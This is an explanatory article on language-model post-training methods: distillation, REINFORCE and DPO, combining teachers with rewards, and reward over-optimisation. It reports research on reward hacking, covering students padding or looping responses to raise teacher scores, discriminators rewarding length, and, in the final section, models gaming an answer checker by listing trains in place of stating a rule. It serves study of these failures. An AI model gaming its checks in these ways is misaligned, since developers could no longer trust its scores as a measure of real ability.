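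They then made JustRL-1.5B the student. When it learned from its own checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, it lost all the gains from that training. Learning from the seven-billion-parameter teacher lowered it to almost the same level, even though that teacher was slightly better than the student. The always-correct student in the three-response example would lose accuracy for the same reason, because the loss measures only how closely the student resembles the teacher, even when the student's own way of answering is better.

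Song and Zheng describe a mathematical counterexample in which a step towards a more accurate teacher makes the student less accurate. Here is an illustration of how that can happen:

| | Student | Teacher | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, wording A | 60% | 5% | −2.5 |
| Correct, wording B | almost never | 75% | high, but rarely sampled |
| Wrong | 40% | 20% | −0.7 |

The teacher is right 80% of the time and the student 60%. But the teacher scores the student's correct wording, A, lower than its wrong answers, so a small training step moves probability from A to the wrong answers and accuracy falls. Accuracy recovers only once the student starts to use B, another correct wording.

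Wang and colleagues look for this problem by checking whether a teacher gives higher average scores to correct rollouts than to wrong ones. The strongest of their four teachers scored wrong rollouts higher, and its student stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. However, their main results list 13.5% for the same teacher, student and method, so the size of the failure is unclear.

A teacher can score right answers higher than wrong ones and still not help the student. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the unhelpful seven-billion-parameter teacher distinguished right from wrong rollouts as well as JustRL-1.5B did. They suggest that its corrections at different tokens partly cancelled each other out, but they haven't tested this.

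Li and colleagues found two ways to make a mismatched teacher and student work better together. One is to start with SFT on the teacher's solutions, which makes the student behave more like the teacher. In a test with Qwen3 models, this improved both early progress and the final result. The other is to use problems, or even just the prompt format, from the teacher's training. Using the teacher's training problems also made the student's outputs much less varied, so they recommend mixing in other problems.

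### Advice on unfamiliar text

The teacher's probabilities are useful only if the teacher can continue well from what the student has written. Li and colleagues took student rollouts of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at different points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. The large translation model had done much better with partial translations, but those were only a sentence long.

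Limits on response length affected training in a similar way. Students did best with a limit of 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. Shorter limits gave too little feedback, and training became unstable in its later stages with limits of 10,000 or 15,000 tokens. In the 15,000-token run, the student's predictions first became very uncertain near the end of its responses, and the uncertainty then spread towards the beginning.

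*Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reproduces the problem in a simple navigation task. Before distillation, the teacher and the student were trained to head for different targets. When the targets were 30° or 45° apart, the student learned the teacher's route. At 60° or more, the student was more likely to enter areas where the teacher's advice was unreliable later in its path. Methods that adjust early steps using later scores then carried the errors in that advice back to the early steps.

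### Repetition and length

A student's text can sometimes change the teacher's predictions so that they match the student's, even though the student hasn't improved. Yu and colleagues call this student-induced teacher hacking. The teacher hacking described earlier came instead from training repeatedly on a fixed set of responses.

Repetition makes the teacher's and student's predictions more similar, because a language model gives a sentence a high probability after seeing it many times in a row. Sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence between the two models by a factor of 63. When Yu and colleagues had the teacher continue from the student's loops, it kept repeating in 93% of cases. One rollout repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. The share of rollouts with loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during training.

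Ordinary on-policy distillation, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, did not improve average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks, which was 6.9% before and after. Responses averaged 22,395 tokens, and 65.5% of them had no properly marked final answer.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, TIDE, trains only on positions where the models differ most and makes two corrections there. The first limits the penalty for tokens the teacher dislikes. The most negative 1% of tokens had been responsible for nearly half of the total update. If a is the ordinary score, the new one is

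2 × (exp(a / 2) − 1)

A small negative score hardly changes, but no score can fall below −2. The −3.40 for "Add" becomes −1.63.

The second correction directly raises the probability of tokens that the teacher prefers but the student almost never generates, like wording B in the example above. The ordinary method rarely reinforces these tokens because it relies on sampling alone.

TIDE raised accuracy to 20.3%, compared with 16.3% for GRPO alone, and cut the average response to 7,294 tokens. Each of its two corrections also raised accuracy on its own, to 18.6% and 18.3%. With a better-matched teacher and student, TIDE scored only slightly higher than ordinary on-policy distillation, 46.7% compared with 45.7%.

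A student can exploit response length without repeating itself. Many implementations average the scores over all the tokens in a response. If a wrong solution of 200 tokens has a total score of −20, its average is −0.1. Adding 1,800 tokens that each score zero raises the average to −0.01, but the solution is still wrong. Wang and colleagues observed this kind of padding. They also observed the opposite, where students wrote a safe opening such as "We are given the problem" and stopped before the reasoning could lower their score. In both cases the average score rose while accuracy fell.

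Wang and colleagues tried two ways to limit extreme token scores. One cuts them off at fixed values, and the other compresses them with a logarithm, which turns −3.40 into −1.48. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which scored 4.5% before training and 22.4% with GRPO. Reinforcement learning had already improved both teachers.

| Teacher | Ordinary scores | Cut off | Compressed |
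|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 28.1% | 28.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 26.7% | 28.1% | 26.8% |

The gains are modest, and the better method depends on the teacher. Wang and colleagues suggest that a distant teacher's extreme scores contain more noise, and that a cut-off removes this noise while compression keeps it.

### A model that teaches itself

When no suitable teacher exists, a developer can use the student itself as the teacher. In on-policy self-distillation, the student answers a problem, and then a copy of the student scores each token of that answer. The copy has extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution, an example or an error message from running the student's code. Training moves the student's predictions towards those of the copy. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) notes that earlier methods typically gave the copy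 the true answer or a verified successful attempt.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that one such method matched GRPO's reasoning performance in 7 to 10 times fewer updates. Because the teacher and student are copies of the same model, they also start with the same tendencies, which should reduce the mismatch that can make a separate teacher unhelpful.

But the copy, like the teacher that could see which box held the prize, has information that the student won't have when it is used. If the copy's prompt contains the answer x = 4, it may give a high probability to writing "x = 4" before the working has established it. It may also give a low probability to checking a calculation that the student should check. An error message about the student's own code seems safer than a full solution, because the student could often get the same information by running the code.

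A copy of the student acting as its teacher can still follow the student's mistakes, even when it has extra information. Song and Zheng describe a study of questions about images in which the teaching copy saw a helpful close-up. As its prompt included more of the student's faulty reasoning, its preference shifted from the correct answer towards the student's wrong one. They also report that in self-distillation, the average KL can be low even when solutions are wrong.

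### Teachers that reveal only text

*SODA* (2026) points out that proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude provide text but not the full token probabilities that on-policy distillation needs. A student can still get feedback on its own responses if its developer first learns a reward from the teacher's text. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the behaviour in a set of demonstrations.

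*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a method of this kind called GAD. It trains a second model, the discriminator, to give the teacher's response to a prompt a higher score than the student's. The student is then trained to raise the score its responses receive. As the student improves, the discriminator keeps learning to find the remaining differences. Across several model families, students trained with GAD did better than students trained with SFT on the teacher's responses.

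*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the discriminator gives the whole response one score, which GRPO uses as the reward. This feedback is less detailed than a teacher's probabilities. The method also needs an initial round of SFT, so it adds to ordinary imitation instead of replacing it.

A discriminator may reward superficial signs of the teacher's style. PARED, a method from Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal's *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), makes this easier to detect because its discriminator takes only eight features of a response as input. These are another model's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, five measures of topic, and length. A developer can then see how much each feature contributes to the reward.

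GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations in the paper's main experiment, half for adults and half for children. The student was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Another language model compared each trained student's responses with those of the original model. The table shows how often it preferred the trained student's responses, excluding ties.

| Training | Preferred |
|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% |
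| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% |
| SFT, then PARED with a fixed discriminator | 58.1% |
| SFT, then reward for helpfulness and harmlessness alone | 73.8% |

PARED improved on SFT with the same demonstrations, but only when the discriminator kept learning. A fixed discriminator had learned that GPT-5.1's responses were longer than the student's, so it rewarded length. The student's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By then the discriminator scored the student's responses above GPT-5.1's in about 92% of comparisons. Updating the discriminator regularly kept the average near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features also solved the problem, letting the fixed discriminator do almost as well as the updated one.

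The results were less favourable for Gemma 3 4B. PARED after SFT reached 61.8%, while rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness directly reached 75.9%.

Limiting the discriminator's input can also remove some of the mismatch between imitation and accuracy. If the input showed only whether an answer was correct, the discriminator could not distinguish student X from the teacher, and X would no longer lose reward for avoiding wording B. But it could still distinguish the student that is always right from a teacher that is right 90% of the time. An updated discriminator would learn to treat mistakes as a sign of the teacher and reward the student for making them.

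## Training directly on the target metric

The methods so far all reward the student for resembling a teacher in some respect. Training on the score removes the teacher from the objective, but a neural network learns by making small parameter changes that improve a smoothly varying quantity, and a checker that returns only 0 or 1 doesn't show which small change would help.

### Learning from a score that has no slope

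The score of a single response is fixed, but the student's average score changes smoothly with its probabilities. If the student writes response y with probability p(y), and y scores R(y), then

average score = Σ p(y) R(y)

A change in the parameters alters p(y) but not R(y). The gradient, which gives the direction of fastest improvement, is therefore the sum of R(y) ∇p(y), where ∇ means the rate of change with respect to the parameters. Nobody can sum over every possible response, but ∇p(y) equals p(y) ∇log p(y), so

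gradient = Σ p(y) R(y) ∇log p(y)

The gradient of the expected score is an average over the student's own responses, so a developer can estimate it from a few rollouts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the log probability of a response splits into a sum over its tokens. The update is therefore the same as SFT on the student's own rollouts, with each weighted by its score. This basic method, REINFORCE, dates from 1992.

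The estimate is noisy because it depends on which rollouts the student generates. Developers reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, b, from every score. This doesn't change the average update, because the terms containing b average to b times the gradient of the total probability. That gradient is zero because the total probability is always 1.

Suppose a student solves a problem 30% of the time, and its only parameter is the log-odds of a right answer.

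| Baseline | Update after a right answer | Update after a wrong answer | Average update | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.70 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 (the average reward) | +0.49 | +0.09 | +0.21 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | +0.21 | +0.21 | +0.21 | 0 |

The student learns from wrong answers only if training uses a baseline. The update then makes a wrong answer less likely, which raises the log-odds of a correct answer, as updates on correct answers do.

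*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average reward as the baseline with the least noise, but the table is a counterexample. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) derives the best constant baseline, which is the average reward weighted by the squared size of each response's gradient. Here it is 0.7. Compared with no baseline, the unweighted average reduces noise in this example only while the student is right less than two-thirds of the time, and adds noise above that.

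GRPO's group average is a baseline of this kind. A variant called RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others, so that a rollout's own reward doesn't affect its baseline. If two of eight rollouts are correct, RLOO gives each correct one a weight of +0.86 and each wrong one −0.29.

### One update to the three-response example

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact update for a model that chooses among a few responses. Each response has an adjustable number, its logit, which determines its probability. The update adds

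step size × probability × (reward − average reward)

to the logit. The table applies this once, with a step size of 1, to students X and Y from the earlier example. The teacher uses wordings A and B 45% of the time each and is wrong 10% of the time.

| | Wording A | Wording B | Wrong | Accuracy | Forward KL from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student X before | 0.890 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 90.0% | 1.41 |
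| Student X after | 0.906 | 0.009 | 0.085 | 91.5% | 1.45 |
| Student Y before | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.300 | 70.0% | 0.12 |
| Student Y after | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.238 | 76.2% | 0.06 |

Both students become more accurate, but X moves away from the teacher while Y moves closer. The update doesn't use the teacher's probabilities, so any change in how closely a student matches the teacher is a side effect. If training continued, Y would pass the teacher's 90% accuracy, and its KL from the teacher would start to rise.

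X also becomes slightly less likely to use wording B, although B is correct. Correct answers that are already common gain more probability than rare ones, so training on the score does not restore variety.

### Early results with text

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) applied REINFORCE to headline writing, translation and image captioning. Training from a random model never converged in a reasonable time. A random model chooses among about 10,000 words at each step, so it almost never writes anything worth reinforcing. After imitation, one of the paper's models was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 words.

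Their method, MIXER, moves gradually from imitation to reward:

1. The model trains on human text with the ordinary loss.
2. It keeps the ordinary loss for most of each sentence but writes the last two or three words itself, and REINFORCE trains those words on the score of the complete sentence.
3. The part that the model writes grows by two or three words at a time until it covers the whole sentence.

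Using both losses without this gradual schedule also failed. The table compares MIXER with imitation and with DAD, which sometimes feeds the model its own previous word during training but keeps the ordinary loss. ROUGE-2 measures how many of the reference's two-word sequences appear in the output.

| Task | Measure | Imitation | DAD | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | ROUGE-2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
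| German–English translation | BLEU | 17.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| Image captions | BLEU | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.2 |

In translation, DAD achieved most of MIXER's gain, which suggests that feeding the model its own words during training mattered more than the reward. In headline writing, DAD did worse than imitation, so the reward probably mattered more there.

Using ROUGE as the reward lowered the BLEU score of generated headlines to 5.8, from 8.2 with imitation, while using BLEU as the reward raised it to 9.3.

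In *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) also trained on the score, but with up to 100 sampled translations per source sentence. Training moved probability towards the translations with higher BLEU. The team added the human translation to each set, so the method still included some imitation.

Training the best imitation-trained model directly on the target metric raised its BLEU score by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five Chinese–English test sets. The gains were only 1.4 points for English–French and 1.6 for English–German. Shen and colleagues suggest that Chinese–English may have gained more because its data had four human translations per sentence instead of one, or because the languages are less alike. Two people also compared 100 pairs of translations without knowing which model produced which. Each preferred the metric-trained model's translation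 in just over half the pairs and the imitation-trained model's in just under a quarter, so the improvement wasn't limited to BLEU.

### Preferences, filters and checkers

Many tasks have no automatic score as convenient as BLEU. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives each response a score, r, and the usual formula for the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is

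σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Reinforcement learning then raises the student's predicted score, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting student. Developers often used an algorithm called PPO, which stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by more than a set fraction since the student generated the rollouts. This limits how much one batch can change the student.

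*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It uses the formula given earlier for the ideal result of tuning with a penalty, in which the new probability is proportional to the old probability × exp(reward / β). As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, this formula can be rearranged to recover the reward from the probabilities:

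reward = β log(new probability / old probability) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. The student's probabilities therefore predict which response people prefer, and DPO trains the student so that these predictions match the recorded choices. For example, if β is 1 and the student has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, the predicted chance that people choose the preferred response is σ(log 4), or 80%.

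DPO differs from imitation because its loss depends only on how the probability of the preferred response changes relative to that of the rejected one. If the student halves the probability of the preferred response and cuts that of the rejected one to an eighth, the loss falls even though the student has become less likely to write the response people chose.

Filtering is simpler. The student writes several responses, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the student trains on the rest with the ordinary imitation loss. This is REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline. If students X and Y each fitted their own filtered responses perfectly, neither would ever be wrong. Y would use wordings A and B equally often, while X would use A 98.9% of the time and B 1.1%.

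| Method | What the developer needs | What training makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Teacher's responses | The teacher's text |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Comparisons, a reward model and fresh rollouts | Responses with high predicted scores |
| DPO | Comparisons and the starting student's probabilities | Preferred responses relative to rejected ones |
| Filtering | Rollouts and a checker | The student's own correct responses |
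| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | Rollouts and a checker | Rollouts that score above average |

Apart from imitation, none of these methods needs a teacher. But filtering and reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the student already writes.

### Why imitation still comes first

Both kinds of training can have the same ideal result. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, when the reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise, the policy with the highest average reward is also the one that gives the correct answer the highest likelihood. The two kinds of training differ in how quickly a weak student reaches that policy.

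In the one-parameter example, a student that is right with probability p gets an update of 1 − p from imitating a right answer and an average update of p(1 − p) from reinforcement learning. The imitation update is 1,000 times as large at a success rate of 0.1%, but only twice as large at 50%.

More rollouts would reduce the noise but not remove this difference. Mei and colleagues prove that, even with exact gradients, the guaranteed gap from the best possible score after t updates is

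gap ≤ 1 / (c² × t)

where c is the lowest probability the best response has during training. If c is 50%, the student is within 0.004 of the best score after 1,000 updates. If c is 1%, the same guarantee takes 2.5 million.

A strong base model can improve through reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning first. In early 2025, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions mixed languages and were often hard to read, so DeepSeek first fine-tuned its main model, R1, on thousands of worked solutions.

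Later experiments suggest that training directly on the target metric works only with a suitable base model. Reinforcement learning alone failed to improve Llama3.2-3B, whereas some Qwen3 models reached higher final scores without SFT. Even Qwen3-8B, one of those models, did better with on-policy distillation before reinforcement learning than with no preparation.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero also had a kind of imitation stage, because pretraining is next-token prediction on text that people wrote. If that text contains some worked solutions, reinforcement learning may only need to make the model produce them more often.

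### Making rare solutions common

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, train a model on a parity task. The model sees a list of numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to give their product. Some training examples are long and show the running product after each number, while the others are short and give only the answer.

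Long examples are easy to learn from because each step is one multiplication, but short ones are extremely hard because the model has to work out the whole product at once. If a quarter of the examples are long, next-token training produces a model that writes a long, correct solution a quarter of the time and guesses the rest of the time, so its accuracy when sampling is 62.5%.

However, the model's accuracy is only 50% when it always picks the most probable token. The first token of a long solution is the first number in the list. A short answer matches that number half the time, so a first token that matches it comes from a short answer more often than from a long solution. The model then assigns a 60% probability to stopping and 40% to continuing, so it stops. Continuing becomes more probable only when long solutions make up more than a third of the data.

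Long solutions are always right and short guesses are right half the time, so each round of filtering doubles the odds of a long solution. The table shows the ideal case.

| | Long solutions | Accuracy when sampling | Accuracy with the most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| After next-token training | 25% | 62.5% | 50% |
| After one round of filtering | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| After two rounds | 57% | 79% | 100% |

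If only 1% of the examples were long, six rounds would be enough. Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simplified model with a reward that checks the whole solution. They also tested transformers on lists of 50 numbers. Accuracy was still at chance after next-token training on about ten million examples, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 100% with a small fraction of that number. Reinforcement learning could fail if it started before the model had learned the long solutions.

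After the imitation stage, the model scored badly because it faithfully copied the mixture of long and short answers in its training data. Reinforcement learning improved the score by making the mixture less like that data.

The pattern also appeared in harder tasks. A small transformer learned to multiply five-digit numbers from examples, a quarter of which included the working. When it always chose the most probable token, its accuracy was close to zero before reinforcement learning and close to 100% after it. When the numbers had seven digits and only a tenth of the examples included the working, the model never learned to produce the long solutions, so reinforcement learning had nothing to strengthen.

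In a test on GSM8K, only 5% of the fine-tuning examples included working. Reinforcement learning quickly raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy to that of a model that had seen working in every example, and then above it. By the end, the model's solutions no longer resembled the fine-tuning data. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that it was drawing on its pretraining, which the parity theory doesn't cover.

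### If sampling adds no information, why does it help?

Training on preferences presents a puzzle. The reward model learns only from recorded comparisons, so it can't contain more information about what people prefer than those comparisons do. The student's rollouts add no human judgments either. In principle, DPO could learn just as much by training on the comparisons directly. (The puzzle is less sharp when a checker runs code or consults an answer key, because it can provide facts that the training text didn't contain.)

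Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that learning a reward and then optimising it can produce the same student as fitting the comparisons directly. Any student defines a reward, which is the log probability it gives to a response. The two methods are equivalent if the reward model can represent exactly the same set of rewards as the student and training finds the best solution each time.

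In practice, offline and online training give different results. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise internet posts, using DPO for both approaches to keep the comparison fair. The offline student trained on recorded human comparisons. The online student wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and the student then trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o preferred the online student's summaries more often, by 10 to 12 points in one set of tests. Applying the online method to a student that had finished offline training also improved it, without any new human data.

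They then tested several possible explanations:

- **More training examples might make the problem easier to solve.** Nearly tripling the number of posts used for online training barely helped.
- **Reward models might benefit more from varied data.** The online method still improved the offline student when all the comparisons came from one model's summaries.
- **The online method might keep the student closer to its starting point.** Both methods used the same penalty for moving away.
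- **Reward models might cope better with unfamiliar responses.** They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which this explanation leaves unexplained.

Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is that checking can be easier to learn than generating, which they call the generation-verification gap. In a maze, for example, a rule for judging routes only has to detect whether a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A model that generates routes has to learn which way to turn at every junction, so it needs more examples.

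A few comparisons may be enough to learn a simple reward. Reinforcement learning then limits the search to students that do well under that reward, instead of all students that might fit the comparisons. The rollouts add no information about people's preferences, but they use computation to find which behavior scores well under the reward.

DPO doesn't get the same benefit offline, although it also learns a reward. It expresses that reward through the student's token probabilities, so learning to judge a response requires learning to write one. In the experiments, reward models that gave one score to a whole summary predicted preferences better than those that computed the score from token probabilities.

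If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when checking is no easier than generating. In one of two tests of this, Swamy and colleagues limited summaries to two words, which makes writing one much simpler. Online training then improved the offline student by at most about one percentage point.

They then returned to full summaries but scored them by how closely their words matched a human-written reference. A reward model would need the reference to score a summary this way, and a model that had it could write it out. The online method gave no improvement here. Another pass of offline training helped slightly, so the student had not reached its limit.

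These results support the explanation but don't prove it. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement by any method, and the team did not directly measure how complex checking and generating are. However, they found that a reward model much smaller than the student picked the best summaries almost as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. If the explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear with unlimited data, because the student could then learn the right response to everything directly. The gap stayed about the same across the amounts of data they tried.

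### Combining the teacher and the reward

A reward measures success but doesn't show which tokens led to it. A teacher's probabilities give feedback on every token, but they measure only how closely the student resembles the teacher. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that simply adding the two losses together worked poorly. On-policy distillation improved quickly and then stalled, reinforcement learning improved slowly but kept improving, and an equal mixture declined late in training. They suggest that distillation brings the student close to the teacher, and the reward can then no longer move it far.

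Their method, Distilled RL, lets the reward decide whether a response becomes more or less likely, and uses the teacher only to decide which tokens change most:

1. The student writes a group of rollouts, and each gets its usual GRPO weight.
2. For each token in an above-average rollout, the method divides the teacher's probability by the student's and limits extreme ratios.
3. It divides these ratios by their geometric mean over the rollout, then multiplies each token's GRPO weight by the result.
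4. Other rollouts keep their ordinary GRPO weights.

Suppose a correct rollout has three tokens with ratios of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. Their geometric mean is 0.32, so the multipliers are 2.5, 1.3 and 0.3. The teacher assigns every token a lower probability than the student does, but training still raises the probability of all three, with a larger push for tokens with higher ratios.

In an earlier example, on-policy distillation made a student's correct wording less likely because the teacher rarely used it. Distilled RL would still make it more likely, because the multipliers are always positive. (Multipliers with a geometric mean of 1 have an ordinary average of at least 1, and 1.4 in this example, so successes also count somewhat more than under plain GRPO.)

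The method does not use the teacher on failed rollouts. Training makes the tokens in those rollouts less likely, so a larger multiplier would push the student hardest away from the tokens the teacher prefers. When Wang and colleagues used the teacher's ratios on failures too, average accuracy fell by 8.8 points for one student and 6.4 for another. Leaving out the division by the geometric mean lowered it by only 1.5 and 1.2 points.

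The table shows average scores on ten mathematics benchmarks. The teacher, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already tuned with GRPO, scored 59.0.

| Training | Qwen3, 4B | Qwen3, 1.7B | DeepSeek's distilled model, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | 39.9 | 31.7 |
| On-policy distillation | 56.0 | 44.8 | 35.3 |
| GRPO | 57.4 | 44.8 | 36.9 |
| Both losses added | 56.4 | 44.9 | 36.5 |
| Distilled RL | 59.0 | 46.5 | 40.0 |

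Distilled RL's lead over the other methods was largest with DeepSeek's model, which reasons differently from the teacher. The largest student matched the teacher's average with Distilled RL, but it scored only 1.6 points lower with GRPO, so most of its improvement could have come from the reward alone.

The teacher affects only above-average rollouts, so it gives no direct help on problems the student always fails. There were still fewer such problems than with GRPO or on-policy distillation, which suggests that what the student learned from its successes carried over to other problems.

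Under Distilled RL, a student can still pick up habits from its teacher that don't affect its reward. In one experiment, the teacher was a copy of the student that became less random when the student's entropy was above 0.5 and more random when it was below. The reward didn't depend on entropy, but the student's entropy still moved towards 0.5 under Distilled RL, which it didn't do under ordinary reinforcement learning. Such imitation can be useful if the teacher's habits are good, but the reward wouldn't remove a bad habit that left the answers correct.

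*MENTOR* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2025) trains small models to use tools, such as a program that runs code, with a reward based partly on the teacher's tool use. When the reward was only for correct answers, the student tended to stop using tools. When the reward required the teacher's exact sequence of tool calls, the student kept making invalid calls. MENTOR instead combines rewards for a correct answer, for using the same set of tools as the teacher in any order, and for making only valid calls.

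A Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 36.3 on six mathematics benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions. It averaged 38.6 with a reward for correct answers, 38.9 with the exact sequence and 40.9 with MENTOR.

Unlike Distilled RL, MENTOR changes which responses get the highest reward. If its three rewards had equal weight, a correct answer reached with different tools would get the same total as a wrong answer reached with the teacher's tools, provided all the calls were valid. The reward for using the teacher's tools can help a student that would otherwise stop using tools, but it can also penalise one that finds a better way to solve the problem.

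## When the target metric is itself a stand-in

Tuning on the target metric only helps if the metric tracks what the developer wants. For example, a mathematics checker compares final answers, while the developer wants sound reasoning. A student might solve 2x + 5 = 13 by subtracting 5 to get 2x = 8, then subtracting 4 from 8 instead of dividing it by 2. The solution earns full reward because the answer, 4, is right. But the teacher would almost never write it, and the method fails on most other equations.

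Imitation trains a model to match its teacher, and later tuning trains it to score well on a metric. The teacher's behaviour, the metric and the quality the metric stands for can all differ. Over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising the metric after quality has begun to fall.

### Better BLEU, no better translations

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes an early case in which the metric rose but quality apparently didn't. Google first trained its models on human translations with the ordinary loss. It then used reinforcement learning, mixed with a little of the ordinary loss, to raise a version of BLEU suited to single sentences. For English–French, the average BLEU of single models rose from 38.95 to 39.92. Human raters then scored translations of 500 sentences from 0 to 6. Each neural system they rated combined eight models.

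| English–French translations | BLEU | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translators | – | 4.82 |

Google offered three possible reasons why the BLEU gain didn't raise human ratings: the sample was small, the gain was too slight for people to notice, or BLEU didn't match what people value. Moving from the phrase-based system to the neural one had added 3.35 BLEU and 0.59 rating points. At that rate, another 0.81 BLEU would add only about 0.14 points.

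Some of the BLEU gain was also possible without reinforcement learning. With plain beam search, reinforcement learning raised BLEU on the development sentences from 30.3 to 32.0, but adjusting the search to favour complete translations of a sensible length raised the untuned model's score to 31.4. For English–German, reinforcement learning slightly lowered BLEU on the test set, from 24.67 to 24.60. Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data because of these doubts.

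Shen and colleagues' readers did prefer metric-trained translations, but in that case the training had added more than 5 BLEU on Chinese–English.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Measuring over-optimisation directly would take human judgments throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models to predict the gold model's choice between two responses, then trained a language model to raise a proxy's score and tracked the gold score as well.

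The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the tuned model and its starting point, the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d × (a − b log d)

The values of a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, chosen for illustration, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 at a KL of 20 nats. It drops to 1.3 at 64 nats and returns to its starting level at 148. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger KL. With the same a and b = 0.3, the peak would be 3.1, at 106 nats.

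Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. Selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score, so part of each gain comes from error, but under simple assumptions this only slows the rise in the gold score.

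The gold model stands in for human judgment, so the experiment doesn't measure any flaws the gold model shares with the proxies. The pattern extends beyond reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to results from methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold score. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

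More preference data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The results fitted a curve based on the square root of the logarithm of that number, and that square root grows by only 40% over the range. Developers can also retrain the reward model as the student changes, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round helps less.

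### Answer checkers and test suites

A program that checks answers avoids the errors of a learned reward model but can have gaps of its own. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "trains with a red car go east". A simple checker tests only whether the rule labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains. To catch this, the team renamed the trains and checked the same response again, because a real rule still works after the names change but a list of the old names doesn't.

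GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained with checkable rewards, sometimes gave lists, while models without that training, such as GPT-4o, never did. GPT-5-mini gave no lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. These models differ in many other ways, so a training experiment is better evidence. Two identical models were trained, one with the simple checker and one with the stricter checker, and only the first developed a growing gap between its scores on the original and renamed trains.

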